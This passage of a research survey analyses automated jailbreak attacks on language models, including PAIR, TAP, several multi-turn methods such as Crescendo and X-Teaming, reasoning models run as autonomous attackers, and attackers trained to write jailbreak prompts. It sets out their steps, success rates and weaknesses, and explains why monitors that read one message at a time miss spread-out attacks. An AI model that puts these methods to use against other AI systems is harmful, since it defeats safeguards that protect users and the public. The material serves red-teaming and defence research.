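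Early successes do not prove that refinement fails, either, because the easier streams tend to succeed first, leaving mostly hard ones. Suppose half the streams have a 40% chance of success on every try and the other half have a 2% chance, with no learning. The success rate would fall from 21% in the first round to 16% in the second and 12% in the third. The rate could therefore fall even if refinement helps somewhat.

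Comparing two methods at the same depth avoids part of this problem. In *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran PAIR for 15 rounds. PAIR found only two jailbreaks after the third round, 11% of its total. Their method, which guides the attacker model with a loss instead of a verdict, found 37% of its jailbreaks after the third round. Later rounds can evidently produce more jailbreaks, but PAIR's feedback seems too coarse for it to benefit much from them.

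In *Tree of Attacks*, Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) found two other weaknesses in PAIR's prompts. Every stream begins with the same input to the attacker model, so many of the first prompts followed nearly identical strategies. Most of the prompts were also off topic, meaning they no longer asked for what the original request did. An off-topic prompt in the history made the next prompt more likely to be off topic too, so these prompts tended to come in runs.

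### Tree of Attacks with Pruning

In December 2023 they published an attack designed to fix both problems, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). It keeps PAIR's attacker prompt and adds branching and two kinds of pruning. Each round has four steps:

1. Branch: the attacker model writes several new versions of each prompt it has kept.
2. First pruning: an evaluator model compares each new prompt with the original request and discards those that ask for something else. The target never sees them.
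3. Attack and score: the target answers the remaining prompts, and the evaluator scores the replies from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the attack.
4. Second pruning: the program keeps the highest-scoring prompts, together with their histories, and discards the rest.

The branching factor is the number of new versions per prompt, and the width is the number of prompts kept. Mehrotra and colleagues used a branching factor of four, a width of ten and at most ten rounds. A single PAIR stream is the special case with a branching factor of one and no pruning.

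Suppose the request is for an eight-word sentence about rain, and the target tends to write longer ones. With a branching factor of four and a width of two, the attacker model writes four prompts. One of them asks about snow, so the first pruning removes it, which saves a query. The target answers the other three with sentences of 15, 11 and 9 words. The second pruning keeps the prompts that led to 11 and 9 words, and the attacker model writes four new versions of each. The next round continues from two different histories, whereas separate PAIR streams would each have started with no history.

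Mehrotra and colleagues compared TAP with PAIR on the same 50 AdvBench requests, with Vicuna as the attacker model and GPT-4 as the evaluator. They also labelled the replies by hand, without knowing which attack had produced each one.

| Target | Success by GPT-4's verdict: TAP / PAIR | Success by human verdict: TAP / PAIR | Average queries: TAP / PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4% / 0% | 4% / 0% | 66.4 / 60.0 |
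| GPT-3.5 | 76% / 56% | 80% / 68% | 23.1 / 37.7 |
| GPT-4 | 90% / 60% | 74% / 60% | 28.8 / 39.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% / 44% | 76% / 58% | 22.5 / 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94% / 78% | 88% / 62% | 16.2 / 40.3 |
| Gemini Pro | 96% / 81% | 76% / 62% | 12.4 / 11.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% / 24% | 42% / 22% | 116.2 / 55.0 |

People usually quote the GPT-4 result, in which TAP succeeded on 90% of requests and PAIR on 60%. The text of the TAP paper gives PAIR's average on GPT-4 as 37.7 queries, but the paper's table lists that figure for GPT-3.5. These averages include failed attacks, unlike those in the PAIR paper.

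TAP beats PAIR on every target in the table under both GPT-4 and human judging, but the gap is usually smaller with the human labels. It shrinks from 30 percentage points to 14 when GPT-4 is the target and from 40 to 18 on GPT-4 Turbo, but grows from 16 to 26 on GPT-4o. The human labels also give reason to question Mehrotra and colleagues' estimate that GPT-4 never missed a jailbreak as a judge. On GPT-4 Turbo, the human labels count 58% of PAIR's attacks as successful, compared with 44% under GPT-4's judging.

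TAP could send up to 400 queries per request, while PAIR could send only 60. In practice, pruning kept TAP far below its limit. It averaged 66 queries even on Llama 2, where it nearly always failed. On Claude 3 Opus, however, TAP used more than twice as many queries as PAIR, which may partly explain why it succeeded more often there.

Mehrotra and colleagues generated 123 new requests after the main experiments to check that they had not tuned TAP to the original set. Against GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 89% of them and PAIR again succeeded on 60%. A model wrote the new requests as variations on the old ones, so these results are little evidence of how either method would do on other subjects.

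### Which part of TAP helps

Mehrotra and colleagues removed or changed parts of TAP in turn, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target.

| Version | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| No off-topic pruning | 72% | 55.4 |
| No branching | 48% | 33.1 |
| Pass-or-fail scores instead of 1 to 10 | 86% | 23.4 |
| PAIR | 44% | 47.1 |

Branching made the largest difference to success. Without it, TAP did little better than PAIR, though it still used fewer queries. An unbranched run of ten rounds can send only about ten prompts, so the average of 33.1 queries implies several runs per request. The 48% success rate therefore comes from many separate chains, much like PAIR's streams, and the tree clearly did better.

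Pruning off-topic prompts mainly saved queries. Without it, the average number of queries was about two and a half times as high. The success rate also fell, perhaps because off-topic prompts took some of the next round's ten places from better ones.

No version removes the second pruning, but the pass-or-fail test nearly removes its effect. Any prompt that reaches the second pruning has already failed, so all the remaining prompts have the same score and the program picks among them arbitrarily. The number of successful requests rose by one out of 50, so ranking the failed prompts brought no measurable benefit in this test. The attacker model could still read the replies, so the result does not rule out that it learned from them.

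### The judge as a stopping rule

TAP's success depended heavily on its evaluator. When GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4 as the evaluator, success on GPT-4 Turbo dropped from 84% to 4%, and the average number of queries fell to 4.4. GPT-3.5 repeatedly classified replies as jailbreaks when they were not, so the attack stopped too soon. Using a list of refusal phrases as the evaluator did equally badly for the same reason. Llama Guard, used without off-topic pruning, reached 26% with an average of 78.7 queries.

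Panfilov and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They ran PAIR with two fixed attacker models and changed only the judge inside the loop. When they used a separate judge to check every prompt from a run, the share of requests with at least one success in 25 tries hardly changed. When they checked only the prompt that the loop's judge had ranked highest, runs with stronger loop judges did better. The choice of loop judge affected which prompt the attack selected but had little effect on the quality of the prompts generated.

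The two results are compatible because a wrong verdict does more harm in TAP, where a false success ends the search and becomes its final answer. Panfilov and colleagues evaluated all the generated prompts afterwards, so a wrong verdict during the search mattered little. They conclude that an expensive judge inside the loop is unnecessary if a better one checks the prompts at the end. Their result also fits the pass-or-fail test, since in both cases better scoring did little to help the attacker model write better prompts.

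### Models as suffix optimisers

Later attacks kept the loop and changed what the attacker model writes or what feedback it gets. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimizable Suffix Is Worth A Thousand Templates*, went back to GCG's adversarial suffix but had a language model write it. In each round of their attack, ECLIPSE, the attacker model writes eight short suffixes, the target answers the request with each one added, and a classifier scores the replies from 0 to 1. The attacker model then receives ten earlier suffixes with their scores, made up of the five best so far and five chosen at random to keep the search from settling too early on one idea. The attack runs for at most 50 rounds, or 400 suffixes.

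By default, the target also serves as the attacker. This works even with Llama 2, which Chao and colleagues had found too cautious for the role. When Jiang and colleagues tried three open models as attackers against one another, Llama 2 was the strongest attacker. Writing a short suffix may be less likely to trigger a refusal than writing a whole deceptive scenario.

ECLIPSE tests feedback more directly than the PAIR experiments do. Jiang and colleagues removed the history of suffixes and scores but kept the same maximum number of tries, which turns the attack into resampling.

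| Target | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 75% | 35% |
| Vicuna 7B | 99% | 94% |
| Falcon 7B | 98% | 97% |
| GPT-3.5 | 97% | 95% |

On the three easier targets, resampling without the history was almost as successful as using it, though it needed more rounds. On Llama 2, the history more than doubled the success rate. This suggests that feedback can look useless on easy targets because there is little left to gain. The history may also help even if the attacker model learns nothing from the scores, because without it the model gets the same input every round and may keep writing similar suffixes. Showing the old suffixes without their scores would separate the two effects, but the experiments do not include this version.

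Jiang and colleagues report a success rate of 75% for ECLIPSE on Llama 2, against 12% for GCG. The comparison favours ECLIPSE because they counted successes using a check for refusal phrases and the same type of classifier that had guided ECLIPSE's search, but not GCG's. They also report 53% for PAIR on Llama 2 with a limit of 400 prompts, far above the 4% in the revised PAIR paper and the 0% in the TAP experiments. On GPT-3.5, they found that PAIR did slightly better than ECLIPSE and needed fewer queries.

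Sabbaghi and colleagues changed the feedback instead. Their program has the attacker model write several prompts from one set of instructions and sorts them by the loss that GCG uses. A second model describes why the better prompts worked, and a third revises the instructions to match. The program scores each revised set of instructions by the lowest loss among its prompts and keeps a pool of the best sets, so it can return to an older one if the new ones are worse. It computes no gradients but, unlike PAIR, needs token probabilities. Against closed models, the attacker has to run the search on a substitute and transfer the prompts. With several transferred prompts per request, this reached a 56% success rate on OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

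In *AutoJailbreak*, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2024) divide attacks that revise their prompts into genetic ones, such as AutoDAN, and those in which a model rewrites the prompt, such as PAIR and TAP. They combined PAIR's written self-assessment and TAP's off-topic check in one attack, using the same model as attacker and target. They tried starting from a long jailbreak template that was already close to working, but the extra text often confused the attacker model, so they went back to the plain request.

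### What the loop gained and lost

The main advantage of PAIR and TAP over gradient attacks is that they can attack any model that answers messages. The person running them needs no graphics processor if the attacker model and the judge are also available as online services. PAIR and TAP also produce readable prompts, so perplexity filters catch them less often than they catch GCG's suffixes.

Readable prompts did not transfer especially well. In the first PAIR paper, prompts that had worked on Vicuna succeeded on GPT-4 6% of the time, compared with 4% for GCG's suffixes. The source model mattered more. PAIR prompts found on GPT-4 worked on GPT-3.5 43% of the time, compared with 12% for those found on Vicuna. TAP produced more transferable prompts than PAIR, but a smaller share of its prompts transferred. Of the prompts that broke GPT-4 Turbo, 24 of TAP's 42 also worked on GPT-4, compared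 with 18 of PAIR's 22. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that PAIR succeeds mainly on requests that are easy on any model, which would raise its transfer rate.

This approach made the attack depend on two models besides the target. The attacker model must not refuse to write the prompts, so in practice it has been an open model with weak safeguards or one whose refusals someone has removed. If the judge mistakes a failed attempt for a success, the attack stops too early.

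Both dependencies appear in a recent test on much stronger targets. Franco (2026) ran PAIR and TAP against three Anthropic models in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, using uncensored open models as attackers. He had 7,826 requests but ran PAIR on only some of them. A panel of five models from different companies checked every success the loop recorded, and at least four had to agree. He also tested PAP, which rewrites a request once using a persuasion technique and gets no feedback.

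| Target | PAIR | TAP | PAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.7% | 8.5% | 3.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.7% | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | not run | 8.8% | 7.6% |

These rates are far below those of 2023, but the judging is also much stricter. On Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed only 15.5% of the successes that PAIR's scorer had recorded, and 54.4% of TAP's. The panel did not review attempts that the scorer had rejected, so the true rates could be somewhat higher. Fable 5 appears stronger partly because it returned no text for many prompts. Among the prompts that got a response, TAP's success rates on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 were almost equal, at 10.1% and 9.7%.

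Successes again came early. On both Fable models, slightly more than half of TAP's recorded successes came in the first round, before the attacker model had seen any reply. On Fable 5.1, PAP's single persuasive rewrite did almost as well as TAP's tree search. On Fable 5, TAP did about twelve times better than PAP. However, Franco's settings let TAP send up to 24 prompts per request, so some of that advantage may come from the number of tries.

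## Experiments with attacks spread over a conversation

PAIR and TAP start a new conversation for every prompt. In 2024, researchers began to automate multi-turn attacks, in which the target's earlier replies stay in its context and the attacker model can build on them.

### How earlier turns affect the reply

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot not to give away the endings of detective novels, and it refuses to name the murderer when a user asks directly. The user could instead ask for a list of the characters, then which of them had no alibi, and finally what the detective says to that person in the last chapter. Each message looks like an ordinary question about a book, and the user's aim is clear only from the sequence.

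Training examples that mostly pair one explicit request with one refusal give the chatbot little practice with attacks spread over several messages. Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, argue that safety training covers harmful requests but not the many innocent-looking questions on related subjects, which models can answer because they learned from web text. A filter that reads one message at a time can also miss an attack made up of such questions.

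In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) measured how individual turns affected Llama 2 70B. Their goal was to get the model to write a paragraph containing a certain swear word. Message A asked about the history of swearing, message B asked about the history of the word, and message C asked for a paragraph using "it". They treated the probability that the last reply would begin with "Sure" as the chance of success.

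| Conversation | Chance of success on the last message |
|---|---|
| B alone | 36.2% |
| A, B | 99.99% |
| B, C | 17.3% |
| A, B, C | 99.9% |
| A, B, then C with the word named | under 1% |

The last two conversations have the same history, and their final requests differ only in whether they name the word. So the history alone was not enough, and the final message also had to avoid stating the objectionable part. This evidence comes from only one short conversation on one model, and a reply that opens with "Sure" may still not provide what was requested, as the GCG experiments showed.

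Defences built for single messages can have the same gap. Circuit breakers are a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. They cut the average success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8%, but *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that 54.2% of automated conversations using Crescendo, the attack by Russinovich and colleagues, were scored as successes against this defence. The model that scored the conversations did not always apply the intended definition of success, so the 54.2% figure is approximate.

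### Planning ahead and reacting

Five well-known attacks differ mainly in how much is planned before the conversation starts, and Crescendo involves the least planning. Its attacker model, GPT-4, receives a description of the method and some examples. After each reply, it uses that reply, a record of the earlier ones and the judge's score to write the next question. In the detective example, it would see the list of characters before deciding what to ask about them.

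ActorBreaker (called ActorAttack in other papers), the attack by Ren and colleagues, writes the whole conversation in advance. GPT-4o lists people and things connected with the subject of the request, chooses one as a starting point and plans a path from there to the goal. It then writes the questions in order, predicting the target's reply to each. The predictions rely on different models answering the same question similarly, which Ren and colleagues consider likely because the models learned from similar data. An optional step changes the questions if the real replies differ from the predictions.

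In *Foot-In-The-Door*, Weng, Jin and colleagues (2025) also prepare the prompts in advance. They named their attack after a finding in psychology that people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one later. A model writes 12 requests that build in steps from a mild version to the full request, and the program sends them in order. The experiments show that gradual escalation works on language models, but not that it works for the same reason as in people.

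Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Attack*, draft a sequence of prompts and then revise it during the conversation. A separate program measures how similar in meaning each reply is to the original request. It gets two replies to every prompt, one with the conversation so far and one without it. Suppose the previous reply had a similarity of 0.40:

- If the new reply scores 0.55 with the history and 0.45 without it, the history is helping, and the program moves to the next turn.
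- If it scores 0.30 with the history and 0.45 without it, the history is getting in the way, and the program goes back a turn.
- If both scores are below 0.40, the program rewrites the prompt.

*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) generates many different plans but writes each message only after seeing the reply to the last one.

| Attack | Plan | Prompts | What steers the attack | After a refusal or setback | Effort per request |
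|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | general instructions only | written in reaction | judge's score for each reply | delete the question and ask differently | ten runs of up to ten rounds |
| Chain of Attack | generated, then revised | drafted, then rewritten | similarity to the request; the judge ends the attack | rewrite the prompt or go back a turn | up to five turns and 20 iterations |
| ActorBreaker | generated | written in advance, with optional changes | the plan, with an optional judge | soften the wording, or restart if the target lacks the knowledge | three conversations of up to five messages |
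| Foot-in-the-Door | fixed scheme of 12 levels | written in advance, with additions | checks for refusals and for replies that fall short | have the last reply revised or add an intermediate request | three attempts, 16 messages on average |
| X-Teaming | 50 generated, ten used | written in reaction | judge's score for each reply | rewrite the prompt or extend the plan | ten conversations of up to seven messages |

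### Recovering from refusals

When the target refuses, Crescendo deletes the refused question from the conversation but keeps it in the attacker model's record. The target then answers the next question without the refusal in its input. Deleting the question is easy through a programming interface, where the attacker's software sends the whole history with every message. On chat websites without an edit button, Russinovich and colleagues had to start the conversation again.

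Foot-in-the-Door also deletes the refused request. It then checks whether the previous reply fulfilled the previous request. If the reply fell short, it points this out and asks the target to revise it. Otherwise, it adds a request halfway between the last accepted one and the refused one.

When Weng and colleagues tested the attack without these repairs, its success rate fell from 92% to 75% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 98% to 59% on Llama 3 8B. The prepared requests therefore accounted for much of the attack's success, but the repairs mattered more on Llama 3. In another test, the attack remained effective with only the last few requests, but did much worse when it jumped from the first few to the final one. Approaching the goal gradually seems to matter more than a long innocent beginning.

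The gain from feedback was larger in Chain of Attack. On 50 requests to GPT-3.5, the drafted prompts succeeded on 28% without revision and 68% with revision. On Llama 2 7B, the rates were 4% and 28%. Some of the gain may come from having more tries, since the version with revision could run for up to 20 iterations.

An experiment by Weng and colleagues also gives some support to ActorBreaker's assumption that models answer alike. They copied whole conversations from attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, including its replies, and gave them to other models as the models' own history. The copied conversations worked on 70% of requests for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 95% when the program attacked that model directly.

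### Cooperating roles in X-Teaming

X-Teaming divides the attacker's side into four roles:

1. The planner, GPT-4o, writes 50 plans in five batches. It sees the earlier batches so that it does not repeat itself. Each plan describes a speaker, a setting and a route from a neutral topic to the goal. The program picks ten at random.
2. The attacker, the open model Qwen 2.5 32B, writes each message from the current step of the plan and the conversation so far.
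3. The verifier, GPT-4o again, scores each reply from 1 to 5. A 5 ends the conversation as a success.
4. The prompt optimiser rewrites a message when the score drops. It works from a written criticism of the failed message, and the program tries up to four rewrites before moving on.

If a plan runs out before the conversation reaches seven turns, the planner adds more steps.

Rahman and colleagues varied these parts on a version of Llama 3 8B with extra training against multi-turn attacks.

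| Plans | Maximum turns | Optimiser tries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 19.5% |
| 10 | 7 | 0 | 70.7% |
| 10 | 8 | 0 | 92.7% |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 87.8% |
| 40 | 7 | 0 | 97.6% |
| 10 | 7 | 1 | 92.7% |
| 10 | 7 | 2 | 97.6% |
| 10 | 7 | 4 | 90.2% |

The optimiser clearly helped, but using four times as many plans without it gave the same best result, so better messages and more attempts were partly interchangeable. All the rates are multiples of 1/41, which suggests a test set of 41 requests. The difference between 97.6% and 90.2% would then be only three requests.

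Ten conversations of seven turns allow up to 70 messages to the target. Each message takes one call to the target, at least one to write the message and one to score the reply, so a request can take about 210 model calls, not counting the planner or the optimiser's criticisms. For the Claude models, Rahman and colleagues used a larger version with 50 plans and ten turns, which allows up to 500 messages and about 1,500 calls. Successful conversations averaged around four turns.

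The extra training for that Llama model used safe conversations that Ren and colleagues had built with ActorBreaker. It reduced ActorBreaker's success rate to 21.4%, compared with 79% on the ordinary Llama 3 8B. It gave little protection against X-Teaming, which uses more varied plans and still succeeded on 91.8% of requests.

### The reported success rates

All the results in this table are self-reported, since they come from the teams that designed the attacks.

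| Attack | Main results | Requests | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | GPT-4 98%, Gemini Pro 100%, counting any of ten runs | 50 from AdvBench | GPT-4, with a second GPT-4 check |
| Chain of Attack | Vicuna 13B 96%, GPT-3.5 68%, Llama 2 7B 28% | 50 from AdvBench | GPT-3.5 |
| ActorBreaker | average of 77.7% on six models, including GPT-4o 84.5% and o1-preview 60% | HarmBench | GPT-4o |
| Foot-in-the-Door | average of 94% on seven models, including GPT-4o 88% | JailbreakBench | GPT-4o |
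| X-Teaming | DeepSeek V3 98.1%, GPT-4o 94.3%; Claude 3.7 Sonnet 96.2% with the larger version | HarmBench | GPT-4o |

Crescendo's 98% counts a request as a success if any of ten runs succeeded. A single run succeeded on 56.2% of requests on average. Counting this way also raises the rates of other attacks. In the same experiment, PAIR's rate on GPT-4 rose from 40% for an average run to 76% for any of ten. The paper's abstract says Crescendo performed 29% to 61% better than other attacks on GPT-4. Those figures are the gaps in average success rate, 16 to 34 percentage points, divided by Crescendo's own average.

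Chain of Attack beat PAIR on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 but not on Vicuna, where PAIR had a 100% success rate. PAIR's rates here (100%, 60% and 10%) match those in the first PAIR paper, which used GPT-4 as the judge. If Yang and colleagues copied them from that paper, the comparison mixes results from two judges.

The paper's text gives 93% for Foot-in-the-Door on GPT-4o, but its table gives 88%. The table is probably right, because only 88% produces the stated average of 94%. The average on HarmBench was 91%.

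Success rates for the same attack also vary between teams. Ren and colleagues report 84.5% for ActorBreaker on GPT-4o, while Weng and colleagues measured 52% on JailbreakBench and 53% on HarmBench. For Crescendo on GPT-4o, Ren and colleagues report 62%, and Rahman and colleagues report 46%. New attacks tend to look better partly because their designers tune them carefully but run older ones with default settings.

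The attacks also had different message limits. Rahman and colleagues compare X-Teaming's 94.3% success rate on GPT-4o with 84.5% for ActorBreaker, the same figure that Ren and colleagues had reported for an attack limited to 15 messages, while X-Teaming could send 70. On Llama 3 70B, ActorBreaker scored slightly higher, with 85.5% against 84.9%.

In X-Teaming, GPT-4o both guides the attack and judges whether it succeeds. Rahman and colleagues found that its verdicts matched those of HarmBench's classifier 84.5% of the time, but those of Llama Guard 3 only 69% of the time.

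### Reasoning models as attackers

Reasoning models write out a plan or an argument before they answer. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver tested whether such models can run a multi-turn attack without a surrounding program of planners and optimisers. They gave four reasoning models a system prompt with the goal and some guidance. For each of 70 harmful requests, each model held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine target models, which produced 2,520 conversations and 25,200 replies.

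GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 each scored every reply from 0 to 5 after the attacks ended. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 were also among the targets, so they scored some of their own replies, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the attackers. Only a 5, which meant detailed guidance that a layperson could follow, counted as a success. On a sample of 100 replies, the average of the three models' scores closely matched the average of the three researchers' scores.

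The headline success rate is 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 requests. A request counted as a success if any of the 36 pairs of attacker and target produced at least one reply with the top score, so the rate is not the share of individual attacks that succeeded.

| Attacker model | Requests with a top score from any target |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87.14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43% |
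| Qwen3 235B | 12.86% |

These rates also combine all nine targets. The preprint by Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gives a 95% confidence interval of 80.77% to 95.07% for DeepSeek-R1. This interval matches 63 successes in 70 trials, rather than a sample of 630 separate conversations. The share of all replies that received the top score was much smaller, from 2.31% for requests about drugs to 7.89% for those about cybercrime.

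Success rates varied just as widely across targets. With all four attackers combined, DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring reply on 90% of requests, GPT-4o on 61.43% and Claude 4 Sonnet on 2.86%. Claude's rate represents two requests and has a confidence interval of 0.8% to 9.8%. All of these targets are older than the leading models of late 2026.

Two control experiments suggest that both the conversation and the attacker's reasoning mattered. When Hagendorff and colleagues sent the requests directly, the most compliant target, DeepSeek-V3, gave a top-scoring reply to only 4.28% of them. They then used DeepSeek-V3, which does not write out its reasoning before replying, as the attacker, with the same system prompt and a random subset of the requests. Only four of 900 replies got the top score.

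This second control includes only one model without reasoning, and the results for Qwen3 235B show that reasoning alone does not make a model an effective attacker. Qwen3 often revealed its planned tactics to the target, and sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes stopped after it had succeeded because its own refusal training took effect.

The attack did not seem to work when the system prompt contained only a short instruction to jailbreak the target. Hagendorff and colleagues had refined the full prompt through extensive testing. It explained how to use several turns, how to deal with refusals and which persuasive strategies to try. The attackers mostly used the strategies it listed and added little of their own.

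A capable model can therefore take over the work of the surrounding program, but it still needed much of the expertise written out for it. A framework can also make up for a less capable attacker, since X-Teaming used a model without special reasoning training. It is unclear which approach works better for the same number of calls, because the study did not compare its attackers with earlier frameworks.

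Hagendorff and colleagues also tested a simple defence. They added a fixed instruction to every incoming message, telling the target to refuse if any earlier prompt had asked for something harmful or escalated towards it. DeepSeek-R1 then got a top-scoring reply to only five of 900 messages, and the highest score in each conversation fell from an average of 4.02 to 2.55. They did not test whether the instruction also caused refusals in harmless conversations or whether an attacker who knew about it could get around it.

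### Four ways to organise an attack

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks*, describe all these attacks as one loop. In each turn, the attacker updates a strategy, uses it and the conversation so far to write a message, receives a reply, and passes the result to a judge. Attacks differ in which part of this loop they use to spread out the harmful aim:

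- Dialogue escalation uses the content of the messages, so that earlier turns make a later request look reasonable.
- Strategy refinement uses the rule for choosing the next move. The rule can be a fixed schedule, a model that reflects on failures, or a policy trained by reinforcement learning.
- Trajectory branching explores several related conversations and uses what happens in one to guide the others. TAP is the standard example.
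- Session splitting divides the goal into parts, requests each part in a separate conversation and combines the answers outside the target model.

An attack can belong to more than one group. Li and colleagues class Foot-in-the-Door as escalation only, and Crescendo, Chain of Attack, ActorBreaker and X-Teaming as both escalation and refinement. X-Teaming runs several conversations per request, but this counts as branching only if information from one conversation guides the others. Two reviewers independently sorted 45 attacks and agreed on 40, so the groups are usable, though some attacks are hard to place.

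The grouping also shows how much a defender must see to detect an attack. Escalation usually becomes clear only to a monitor that reads the whole conversation. To detect session splitting, a monitor would have to connect several conversations, because each one may look harmless by itself. Longer conversations also give an attacker more text and more queries, and Li and colleagues ran controlled experiments to separate the effects of these from the effect of how the attacker organises the attack's aim.

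## Experiments in training the attacker

In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker model's weights stay fixed. PAIR can use its earlier attempts at a request, but it starts the next request from scratch. Training adds an outer loop in which a program runs the attacker on many requests, scores the results and updates the attacker's weights, so a tactic that worked on one request becomes more likely on others.

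Training an attacker moves much of the work to before the attack. Once trained, the attacker can write a new prompt in seconds, but training may take tens of thousands of queries, which query budgets usually leave out.

### Retraining on successful suffixes

An earlier system, AmpleGCG, trained a model on suffixes that GCG had found, so its developers had to run GCG many times first. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Self-Tuning LLMs for Enhanced Jailbreaking Capabilities*, removed that step by having the attacker learn from its own successes. Their attacker, ADV-LLM, starts as a copy of the target and goes through five rounds:

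1. Sample: for each request, the attacker extends a starting suffix one token at a time. The program keeps the versions that make the target most likely to begin with an agreeing phrase.
2. Check: the target answers the request with each remaining suffix. Any reply without a refusal phrase counts as a success.
3. Retrain: the program trains the attacker to produce all the successful suffixes found so far when it receives the matching requests.

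The sampling becomes less random with each round, so the search starts broad and then narrows. The first step uses the target's token probabilities but no gradients.

To make the search easier, Sun and colleagues also wrote a readable starting suffix for each target and replaced GCG's standard opening with the phrase the target normally uses when it agrees to help. On Llama 3, these two changes cut the average loss from 3.13 to 0.54 before any training, so some of the attack's success comes from work done by hand. Training still mattered for the harder targets, Llama 2 and Llama 3, which usually took more than one round to jailbreak, while one round was often enough for Vicuna.

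The table shows the success rates with GPT-4 as the judge, the strictest of the three that Sun and colleagues used.

| Target | Requests | One suffix | Up to 50 suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 520 from AdvBench | 54% | 94% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100 from another set | 10% | 60% |
| Llama 3 8B | 520 from AdvBench | 69% | 98% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100 from another set | 24% | 98% |

The attacker had trained on the same AdvBench requests it was tested on. With one suffix per request, it did far worse on the other set, so the AdvBench figures overstate how well it handles new requests. Fifty suffixes per request closed the gap on Llama 3 but not on Llama 2.

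Suffixes from the attacker trained on Llama 3 also transferred to GPT-4 Turbo, where they succeeded on 10% of requests with one try and 49% with 50 tries. On the same 50-try test, the success rate was 100% by the refusal-phrase check and 91% by Llama Guard. Sun and colleagues used refusal phrases to pick training examples, so the training rewarded suffixes that prevented a refusal, whether or not the reply was useful. They acknowledge this weakness and say they chose the simple check to save computation.

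The whole process took 1.5 to 2 days on eight A100 graphics processors, or roughly 290 to 380 processor-hours.

### Learning from better and worse prompts

ADV-LLM learns only from successes and treats them all alike. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, June 2026) introduces Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), which instead trains the attacker on comparisons between prompts.

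The attacker in IHO is a diffusion language model, which fills in blanks anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. It receives the start of a compliant reply and fills in a 32-token prompt that could have come before it. It therefore needs no written instructions about tactics, unlike PAIR's attacker model. Training runs for six cycles:

1. The attacker writes 15,360 prompts for 60 training requests, or about 256 per request.
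2. The target answers them, and a judge called StrongREJECT scores each reply from 0 to 1.
3. For each request, the program takes the best and worst 3% of the prompts, drops any of the best that still scored too low, and pairs the rest.
4. The program updates the attacker on these pairs until its average score stops improving. The next cycle then samples new prompts from the updated attacker.

The update uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard way to train a model on preferences. For each pair, it minimises

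L = −log σ( β [ log π(p⁺)/π₀(p⁺) − log π(p⁻)/π₀(p⁻) ] )

Here p⁺ is the better prompt and p⁻ the worse one, π is the probability that the current attacker writes a given prompt, and π₀ is the same probability for the original attacker. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from the original attacker. At the start of training, π equals π₀, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the better prompt's probability and halves the worse one's, the bracket becomes 1.386. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626.

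This formula does not depend on the target's weights, so the target can be a whole system, such as a model with a filter that replaces harmful replies with refusals.

Limbach and colleagues tested the attackers on 40 JailbreakBench requests kept out of training. Each attack could make 512 tries per request, and success required a StrongREJECT score above 0.8. Jailbreak-R1, one of the comparison attacks, is an earlier attacker trained by reinforcement learning.

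| Target | GCG | PAIR, first prompts only | Jailbreak-R1 | IHO's attacker before training | IHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 80% | 65% | 78% | 53% | 90% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60% | 40% | 68% | 50% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 0% | 12% | 17% | 25% | 72% |
| The same, with a filter | cannot run | 0% | 10% | 20% | 57% |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 10% | 12% | 38% | 23% | 45% |

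IHO's lead is largest on the model with circuit breakers. On plain Llama 3, an attack that only makes random changes to the text reached 72%, close to IHO's 80%. The table's PAIR results come from 512 streams of one round each, with no refinement, so they do not show whether training beats refinement.

The 512 tries also don't include the training queries. Six cycles of 15,360 prompts make 92,160 queries to the target, or 1,536 per training request, plus the queries for checks during training. The same team measured about 1.2 seconds on an A100 to write, answer and judge one sample with small targets. At that speed, the training samples would take about 31 hours on one A100, not counting the training updates. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests IHO takes less compute to train than ADV-LLM.

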